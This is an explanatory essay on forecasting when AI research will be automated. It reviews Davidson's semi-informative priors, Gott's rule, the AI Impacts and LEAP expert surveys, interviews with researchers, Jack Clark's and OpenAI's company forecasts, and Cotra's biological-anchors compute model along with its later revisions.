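Davidson combined these ways of counting by giving each a starting weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had implied AGI was likely by 2020. The same adjustment works for first-trial probabilities. If someone starts with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the 64 failures reduce the weight on 1/10 to 7%.

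Davidson's final figures were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. The ends of these ranges come from combining several pessimistic or several optimistic choices. He also calculated the chance by 2036 if AGI had not arrived by 2025, which on his definition it had not. The central estimate then drops to 4.6%, mostly because eleven years remain instead of sixteen.

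### Does the method assume that AGI will come?

Without the separate weight on impossibility, $m/(N+n+m-1)$ approaches 1 as $m$ grows, which makes success certain in the very long run. In the earlier notation, $p$ is 1, so these dates are already answers to Karnofsky's conditional question.

Even if automation is certain to happen eventually, it could take an extremely long time. If trials are percentage increases in researcher-years, they become rare once the workforce stops growing. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. This gives a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years.

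Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible changes the near-term figures only slightly. In the example with 70 failed years, an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible would have grown to 12%, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years would fall from 2.6% to 2.3%. The probability of impossibility grows much faster if AGI was initially expected to be easy. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, an initial 20% would have reached 67% by 2020. Davidson considered this implausible and took it as a reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities.

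His published figures include this chance of impossibility, so answering Karnofsky's question requires a small correction. Even if the weight on impossibility had grown from 10% to 15%, removing it would raise the chance of AGI by 2100 from 20% to only about 24%, and the conditional median would still be after 2100. The dates are late mostly because the method assumes AGI is hard, and doubts about whether it is possible make them only slightly later.

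### Will the wait last as long again?

A much simpler rule uses only the length of the wait so far. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in 1993 that if someone encounters a thing at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the first half, in which case the thing will last at least as long again. By the same reasoning, there is a 95% chance that the remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times the time so far. After a wait of 70 years, the median remaining wait is another 70 years, which gives 2096. The 95% range runs from less than two more years to more than 2,700 more years.

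Under the Lindy effect, a similar rule of thumb, the longer a book or an idea has survived, the longer it is likely to survive. Applying either rule to AI means forecasting more failure because past efforts have failed for a long time.

Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer, a median wait of 71 more years, and Davidson objected to it for the same reason. A person who sees a month-old building should not expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last far longer. Age is a good guide to how much longer something will last only when it has already lasted much longer than anyone expected. AI research has not reached that point if the first-trial probability was 1/300, so Davidson's method gives a median of 2395 in the example, compared with 2096 from Gott's rule.

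A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought that Gott's reasoning pointed to an earlier date, because more people wonder when AI will arrive as its arrival gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks does so during the last doubling before it arrives. But this argument works only if interest keeps growing until AGI arrives, and if people today can treat themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever ask, including those not yet born.

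### What the method leaves out

Some critics reject the idea of trials altogether. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, argued that research has no clear "first trial" and that we could infer nothing about later trials from its probability. Davidson agreed that research isn't a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success, but argued that the results depend mainly on how hard AGI looked at the start and how much effort has gone in since.

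He tested this by supposing that AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. If the chance of success in the first century stays at 25%, requiring two breakthroughs instead of one raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because success becomes less likely in the earliest decades and more likely in later ones. But this holds only if nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain. Under Laplace's rule, knowing that three independent breakthroughs were still missing after 64 years of work on each would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%. So one fact about the state of the technology can change the estimate more than all the choices about start dates and trials.

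The main objection to the method is that it excludes every such fact. The person in isolation would give the same odds in 2026 whether the best AI could barely hold a conversation or was already doing most of a company's programming. Davidson accepted this and offered his figures as a starting point for people to adjust after looking at AI itself. He also said the exercise would stop being useful once people could measure how fast a field was approaching its goal or see clear precursors of success. METR's time horizons now provide a measure of speed, although forecasters still disagree about what task length would amount to automated research.

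This method can now tell us little about when research will be automated. Its most durable result is Davidson's finding that past failure alone could not push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, which weakens the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. Anyone who went lower on this kind of evidence must have believed from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

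The starting point also determines how strong the newer evidence has to be. A 4.6% chance means odds of about 1 to 21, so reaching even odds would take evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. From the low end of Davidson's original range, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely, and from the high end, less than five times. One would expect rapid progress in AI before AGI, but it could also come before a long stall, so people will disagree about how much it raises the odds. Davidson suggested expert surveys as one source of further evidence. The surveys gave AGI a higher chance in the coming decades than his method did, and he advised readers to move their estimates towards the surveys to the extent that they trusted them.

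## What do AI researchers and forecasters expect?

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about when machines will be able to do everything human workers do. Its latest results, published in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, cover answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042.

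*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015 and received 352 replies. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues. For the latest survey, AI Impacts emailed almost 20,000 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey taken in | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
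|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between the first survey and the latest, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight years passed between the surveys, and researchers moved their forecast date 19 years earlier. The passage of time alone would have pushed that date later, so the researchers must have been reacting to what AI could do.

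The biggest change, 13 years, came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to researchers from the original two, so the wider choice of venues doesn't explain the change.

### Why AI research came out later than HLMI

AI Impacts also asked when machines could do the job of an AI researcher better and more cheaply than a person. In 2016 the combined forecast for this was about 2104, 43 years after the forecast for HLMI. That order is impossible if respondents understood both questions literally, because HLMI includes AI research tasks.

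The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had roughly the same views about AI. Most of the 43-year gap therefore probably comes from the difference between the questions, and individual respondents weren't necessarily contradicting themselves.

One of the two groups considered "every task" all at once. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the other group first gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and finally gave a date for all occupations. Thinking about that job might explain why their date for full automation of labour was so late, but it can't explain a late date for AI researchers, because that question came earlier.

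When a question names a job, respondents may think of everything a person in that job does, including parts that nobody would list as a task. The respondents were also AI researchers themselves, and in 2016 they expected AI to be able to work as a surgeon by 2053, half a century before it could do their own job. They may have understood better than anyone how hard AI research is, or they may have overestimated its difficulty.

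The answers about jobs aren't very consistent either. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia forecast that it would take 104 years to automate all jobs and 109 years to automate the job of AI researcher alone. The five-year difference may only be noise, but people who counted AI research among "all jobs" should have forecast its automation clearly earlier than that of all jobs.

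Between 2016 and 2023, respondents' expected date for AI researchers moved earlier, while their dates for the other three jobs moved later. They also expected AI to do parts of an AI researcher's job quite soon. In 2023 they gave at least an even chance that by 2028 it would be feasible for AI to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further for some purpose) without help. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could make it happen in less than a year if it chose to.

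Answers to another question from 2023 support the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 years they gave for full automation of labour. The calculation is crude, but it doesn't require respondents to imagine machines that can do every job.

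Articles that give a date from the surveys mostly give only the one for HLMI. When Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, he looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later date for occupations.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

As well as varying the milestone, the researchers asked half of the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. A person with a settled view should give the same forecast either way, but the two halves gave very different ones. These are the median answers from 2023:

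| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will HLMI be 50% likely? | 20 years |
| How likely is HLMI within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is HLMI within 40 years? | 50% |
| In how many years will full automation of labour be 50% likely? | 70 years |
| How likely is full automation of labour within 50 years? | 10% |

HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2043 on the first answer and by 2063 on the third. In the curves Grace and colleagues fitted to all the answers, HLMI reached a 50% chance after 17 years for people who named years and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 averages the two groups.

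Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts. The first survey's researchers averaged the two because they found no clear guidance in earlier studies of forecasting. The gap may arise because having to name a year for 90% leads people to imagine that the milestone arrives, while people asked for a probability can answer 0%. A list of years such as 10, 20 and 50 may also suggest what range is sensible.

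Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed much the same. In 2023, even the respondents who were asked for probabilities, which leads to later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022. So researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, although it's much harder to say what date they expected.

### Disruption and "never"

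Only the people answering the HLMI question were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." The people asked about occupations gave a later date, which could therefore account for wars, pandemics and other setbacks that the first group left out.

This can explain only a small part of the gap unless the respondents were extremely pessimistic. In the 2023 survey, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, assuming no disruption. In Adamczewski's figures, full automation of labour did not reach a 20% chance until 2051, so its chance by 2047 was below 20%. Suppose the two groups agreed about everything else, and let $q$ be the chance of no major disruption. Then the overall chance by 2047 is at least $0.5q$, even if disruption would stop automation completely. For that to be below 20%, $q$ must be below 40%, so the respondents would have had to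 put the chance of a major disruption of science within 24 years above 60%.

The survey also gave respondents no simple way to answer "never", and some who had to name a year seem to have written enormous numbers instead. The median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Averaging the years directly would give a meaningless result, but averaging the fitted curves avoids this.

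Those curves cause a different problem, because a gamma distribution always approaches 100%. The median answers in 2023 were a 0% chance of full automation of labour within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Someone who gave those answers might think the chance of it ever happening is only 15%, but the fitted curve would still pass 50% at some point and then approach certainty. In the notation used earlier, the respondents gave points on the unconditional distribution $F$, but the researchers fitted curves that assume $p = 1$.

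This makes little difference to the median for HLMI, since the 50% point falls within the 40 years that respondents considered. It matters far more for full automation of labour, where the date of 2116 is 43 years beyond the last year that anyone in the fixed-years group was asked about, and the same method doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski tried several other families of curves, and they barely changed the combined results. But every ordinary probability distribution reaches 100%, so he couldn't test what would happen if some respondents meant "never".

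He also found that respondents were divided on when labour would be fully automated. Many respondents' curves were close to 0% for 2080 or 2100, many others were close to 100%, and fewer were in between. Few respondents therefore held a view close to the median of 2116.

Adamczewski treated HLMI and full automation of labour as two versions of one question, gave them equal weight, and took the median of the individual curves. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though the middle half of respondents' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. The combined date is a useful summary, but if one of the two questions misled people, the best estimate would be near the date from the other.

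### Whose opinions the surveys collect

The survey samples may be biased in two opposite directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents. As the next pages show, employees of these companies tend to expect automated research sooner than academics do.

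The low response rates may matter less than they appear to. In 2016, when 21% replied, the researchers compared respondents with a random sample of nonrespondents and found the two groups similar in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. The groups could still have differed in their opinions, but the invitation hadn't mentioned the survey's subject, so people with strong views on it had no special reason to reply.

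Forecasts varied much more by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Graduates from Asia also gave earlier dates in 2022 and 2023. Seniority and number of citations, which might indicate expertise, had almost no relationship to the forecasts. If people with the same training and similar publication records differ by 44 years depending on where they studied, their forecasts probably reflect general attitudes to technology as well as technical knowledge.

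### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute addresses some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. When the same people answer each time, a change in the forecast is more likely to mean that they have changed their minds.

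In April and May 2026, the panel's conditional median for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are close even though the two groups have different strengths. AI experts know the technology but may not be especially good at forecasting, while superforecasters have shown skill at forecasting other subjects.

The panel's dates are surprisingly late next to those from AI Impacts. The experts' date for AGI is 2050, eight years after the 2042 date for HLMI, and it would be later still if it didn't assume that AGI arrives by 2100. Yet AGI as the institute defines it should in some respects be easier to reach than HLMI, because it excludes jobs that are mainly physical and doesn't have to be cheaper than people.

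Some of the difference may come from the details of the questions. The institute requires a commercial product and the panel's agreement, while AI Impacts asks only what is feasible and, for HLMI, excludes disruption. But these details seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the two groups of experts probably do disagree.

Asking a panel to judge its own question also led to a mistake in the institute's first report. For one question about scenarios of AI progress, panellists predicted how the panel would later judge what had happened. The institute initially presented their answers as the probability of each scenario, and corrected this after readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. The two can be very different, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The initial presentation would have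 treated that answer as a 25% chance of rapid progress.

The panel disagreed widely even about a task much narrower than automating a field of research. In 2025 the institute asked about the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter put it at 30% or lower, a spread that a median alone doesn't show.

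### What researchers say about automating their own field

None of these surveys shows why people chose their dates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits. The interviewers found them through publications, conference workshops, professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees.

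Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first makes programmers faster, then takes over parts of research while people choose the direction, and eventually runs whole research projects. One company researcher thought that a model that was very good at coding would already be close to very good at machine-learning research. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

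The interviewees disagreed about how hard the last steps towards automating research would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear route through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen interviewees, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out experiments and knowing which ones are worth doing, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI can already produce plenty of ideas, so the difficulty is in recognising the good ones.

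A PhD student explained why judging research ideas might be hard for AI to learn. Most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data, and the valuable ideas are exceptions. If the student is right, coding could be automated well before research, and a forecast for one would be a poor guide to the other.

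Others expected computing power or data to set the limit. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. They could agree that AI will be able to do a researcher's work and still expect progress to speed up much less than the other interviewees did.

The study doesn't provide a median date, and its numbers can't represent the whole field. The authors invited 182 people, chosen partly for their interest in the subject, and defined automation loosely as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. One author created the categories alone, and an AI system sorted the interviewees into some of them. The interviewees did give reasons for the dates they predicted, and later evidence can support or undermine those reasons.

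A newer poll asked for dates but has its own weaknesses. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026. About 26% said that AI that could speed up its own research and development already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. Another 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and only 2.9% chose "never".

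The low share who answered "never" is the most useful result, since AI Impacts didn't offer that answer. But the poll was small, and the milestone was vague enough that a quarter of respondents thought AI had already reached it. Using AI to write code for the next model might count as AI speeding up its own development, though it wouldn't satisfy Cotra's test for full automation.

### Forecasts from inside the companies

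People building AI systems tend to give the earliest dates. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories do. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development without human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% or more by the end of 2028. He didn't expect it in 2026.

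If the probability builds up evenly during 2028, Clark's median falls in the second half of that year. His figures imply that if 2027 ends without this kind of AI, the chance of it arriving in 2028 is about 43%, since 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall in that year. His forecast doesn't assume that this kind of AI will ever arrive, so the 40% left after 2028 includes both later dates and "never".

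Clark's milestone is an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor without help, even if it works more slowly than a company's staff. He expects that fairly uncreative AI could keep improving itself, but more slowly than AI that has new ideas. In Cotra's terms, the milestone is closer to adequacy, where AI can keep research going without people, than to full automation. A company could reach it in 2028 and still have good reasons to employ researchers for years.

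Clark argues that AI research is mostly routine engineering. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it, and repeat. Important new ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), appear only occasionally. He thinks AI can already do much or perhaps all of the engineering, citing tests of research skills. In one, AI systems had to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the original code. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

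His evidence is weaker on originality. Small language models that the best AI systems had trained further scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions that human experts had trained. He also mentions Move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Ten years later, he could not think of a more impressive insight by an AI, and he counted this as weak evidence against his forecast.

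OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can sensibly set a goal that it has less than an even chance of meeting, so without a stated probability, the date can't be compared directly with Clark's forecast or with a survey median. OpenAI will also be the first to judge whether its system counts as an automated AI researcher.

Insiders do have evidence that others lack, because they see models before release and watch colleagues use them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that can do research for their own use, and only a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep it to themselves, outsiders will base their forecasts on increasingly old information. Company researchers also said they had seen confident objections to AI progress fail one after another.

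But companies benefit when investors believe the companies are close to automating research. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations to do so. Some interviewees thought this encouraged companies to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at these companies, so their forecasts may reflect beliefs they held before they had any special access.

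Academics have incentives too, so their late forecasts may also need some adjustment. One professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another interviewee said that academics who talk about AI rapidly improving itself risk being treated as cranks, and a company researcher believed that academics feared losing funding.

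Former employees are a useful comparison because they know the companies from the inside but no longer depend on them for a salary, though they may still own shares. The four in the interview study had mixed views on whether the path to automated research was clear, while most of the current employees thought it was. Four people are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and their inside knowledge may be out of date.

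Clark's forecast depends less on trust than most because the Anthropic co-founder says he based it mainly on published papers and publicly available products. Readers can check for themselves whether the test results support his dates. A forecast that an insider bases on unreleased models deserves more weight if the claims about those models are true, but outsiders can't confirm them until the company gives someone independent access.

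## What does growth in computing power imply about the date?

Outsiders can track the growth of computing power without access to companies' unreleased models. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used that growth to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, treated Cotra's result as a forecast of PASTA.

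Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain as a guide. She then projected when someone could pay for that much computation.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second. She assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many, because she judged 2020 designs to be less efficient than the brain. That makes $10^{16}$ operations per *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second.

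If such a model resembled the neural networks of 2020, it would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Models with more parameters need more examples to learn from. Cotra put these quantities into a formula:

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations per subjective second, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples, which she took from studies of existing models. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour helped. That is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company.

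With $H$ at 32 seconds and about 22 trillion examples, the formula gives $10^{16} \times 32 \times 2.2 \times 10^{13}$, or about $7 \times 10^{30}$ operations.

Cotra was less sure of the horizon length than of anything else in the model. She imagined a developer who devotes a fixed share of the training data to the quickest skills, the same share of what remains to the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. A share of 80% gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while a share of 20% gives 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much computation for training. Nobody knew which share was more realistic, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons, each a separate hypothesis.

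Three other hypotheses rest on different facts about biology. For the lifetime hypothesis, Cotra multiplied the brain's $10^{15}$ operations per second by the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32, which gives $10^{24}$ operations. She then multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. She estimated that the language model GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes.

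For the evolution hypothesis, she added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, with $10^{21}$ of them alive at any time, each doing 10,000 operations per second. Over $10^{16}$ seconds of evolution, that comes to $10^{41}$ operations. The genome hypothesis assumes a model that has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome, and has to learn over horizons of years.

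| Hypothesis | Median training computation (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

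The weights are Cotra's judgements. She gave the lifetime hypothesis little weight because, if it were true, companies could probably have trained a transformative model already and would have had a strong incentive to do so. For the same reason, she ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ operations, roughly what it took to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, and reduced the probability of requirements between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$.

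### When someone could pay for it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has summarised the second half of the report. Cotra assumed that:

- the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years or so, until it had fallen a millionfold;
- spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP;
- better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between hypotheses.

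Multiplied together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. For each year, Cotra compared the compute a developer could afford with her probability distribution for the compute required. If 30% of that distribution lies below the affordable amount, the chance that the computation is affordable by that year is 30%.

Epoch AI reports that the result was a chance of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She also published a conservative version, with a median of 2090, and an aggressive one. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chances by 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive version.

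Cotra left 10% for "none of these", and thought 25% would also be defensible. For simplicity, she counted all of these cases as no transformative AI this century, so a forecast that assumes it will come eventually shouldn't treat them as cases where it never does. For example, a requirement of $10^{43}$ operations would fall in this group, and someone might meet it in 2150 or find a method that needs fewer operations.

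Even if the whole 10% meant "never", the conditional median would be the year when the overall chance reaches 45%, which is about 2049 on a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures. If everything after 2100 also meant "never", the median would be about 2046. Removing doubt about whether automation will happen therefore brings the date forward by at most six years, while switching from Cotra's best guess to her conservative assumptions pushes it back by about forty.

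### How quickly growth closes a gap

An invented threshold shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose automating research takes a training run of $10^{30}$ operations with the algorithms in use today. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, so the threshold is 2,000 times as high. If training runs grow 5-fold each year, the wait is

$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 5} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}$$

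If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the wait falls to 2.8 years. Both waits start from the training run. Counting from xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 gives early 2030 without the gains in efficiency and spring 2028 with them.

As long as computing power keeps growing exponentially, even a huge error in the threshold changes the date fairly little. A threshold a thousand times as high would add 4.3 years if growth is 5-fold a year and 2.6 years if it is 15-fold.

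### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, whereas she had earlier pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. If that automation made the field ten times as fast, ten more years of work towards building an AI scientist would take only one.

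Part of the ten-year revision therefore comes from changing the milestone from something close to PASTA to the automation of AI R&D. The revision is also a prediction about science only if automating AI research speeds it up that much. One commenter doubted that it would, because the record scores that had surprised Cotra came mostly from fairly simple methods and a lot of computing power, which automated researchers would not have provided.

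The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn difficult new skills as efficiently as people do, and could acquire this ability only through long, compute-intensive training episodes. A model that speeds up AI research might not need this ability, since it can work on tasks close to those it was trained on. Her median estimate for short horizons is 3,000 times lower than her median for medium ones.

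Some evidence pointed to a later date. Companies had been slower to make useful products from language models than Cotra expected. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study also found that developers should increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed that data would grow more slowly than that. A brain-sized model would therefore need more data and more computation than she had estimated. A commenter found it odd that a discovery about how to train models more efficiently should push the date back. It does so only if the size of the model is fixed in advance by comparison with the brain.

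### Davidson's gradual version

In Cotra's model, a training run either reaches the threshold or falls short. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, instead modeled AI as able to do a growing share of cognitive tasks as effective compute rises, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and how long the transition would take.

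Suppose the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. The gap would take 3.4 years to close if effective compute grew 15-fold a year, or 5.7 years if it grew 5-fold. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years, with AI well beyond human ability within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. His model also lets AI speed up its own development, which moved its median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

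The slope makes the forecast easier to test, because someone who can measure the share of tasks AI does today can estimate how far AI is from doing the rest. If there were a single threshold, a decade of useful but limited AI would be little evidence of how close it was. But the date for automated research depends on where research tasks lie on the slope, and weighting tasks by economic value doesn't show where they lie. AI could automate research well before the last few per cent of tasks, or among them.

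### Is the brain the right yardstick?

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible with about $10^{15}$ operations per second, but a different kind of system might need more or less. In 2020 Cotra calculated that, judging by brain size, the AI models of the time should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She thought this was not obviously wrong. It is hard to say more than that, because GPT-3 and bees have such different abilities, such as writing English and navigating back to a hive.

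A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update argued that brains may be larger than they need to be. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in information faster, and both are very hard to evolve. A developer can add more data, so a model much smaller than the brain might reach human ability. Another commenter replied that a small model with long training might match a person's existing skills but would learn new ones more slowly, and that fast learning is most of what people mean by intelligence. A third pointed out that a newborn's brain is the product of a very long training process.

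Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method entirely and expected AI to come sooner. He thought researchers would discover new approaches that no measure of efficiency could capture, and that they would have decades to do so if current methods would take until the 2050s. No such approach has replaced current methods so far. Those methods have improved faster than Cotra expected, which seems to support Yudkowsky's doubts about the late date more than his reason for them.

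A developer that can afford a training run also needs suitable data, and must build the model and get it to work. One commenter put the public text available for training at about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), against the 22 trillion examples in Cotra's median case, but noted that developers could also use video, audio and human feedback. Another expected developers to learn to do more with less data now that it was a bottleneck. Cotra thought her forecasting model's near-term chances were too high because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and its long-term chances too low because researchers would find other routes.

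Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that training one giant model is an unusually crude way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a soft upper limit on when AI arrives by any route. That limit is only as reliable as the assumed growth in computing power. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that if computing power grows indefinitely, it will eventually pass any threshold, however absurd, so the conclusion mostly restates the assumption about growth.

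### What has happened to growth since

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, most of it from higher spending.

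Cotra's forecast was furthest off on algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison, which used Epoch AI's data. According to that comparison, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. (Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 come to less than 3.6, as calculated above.) More computation contributed a factor of 3.6 to the actual growth, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0, compared with the factor of about 1.3 that Cotra and Davidson had expected from algorithms.

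Over ten years, annual gains of 1.3-fold make training 14 times as efficient, while annual gains of 3-fold make it 59,000 times as efficient. Cotra had relied mainly on the image-recognition result that Davidson also used, a 44-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

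Later research found that the speed of efficiency gains varies about tenfold between tasks, and that gains come faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have more to improve. This explains much of the error, but it also means the new figure of 3.0 may not be right for automating research either.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030. The new date agrees with other people's forecasts, but this doesn't confirm the method, because AGI had not arrived when Crox made the calculation. Cotra was right that more computation would keep producing better AI, but wrong about how fast effective compute would grow. Events so far provide little evidence about whether the brain sets the right threshold.

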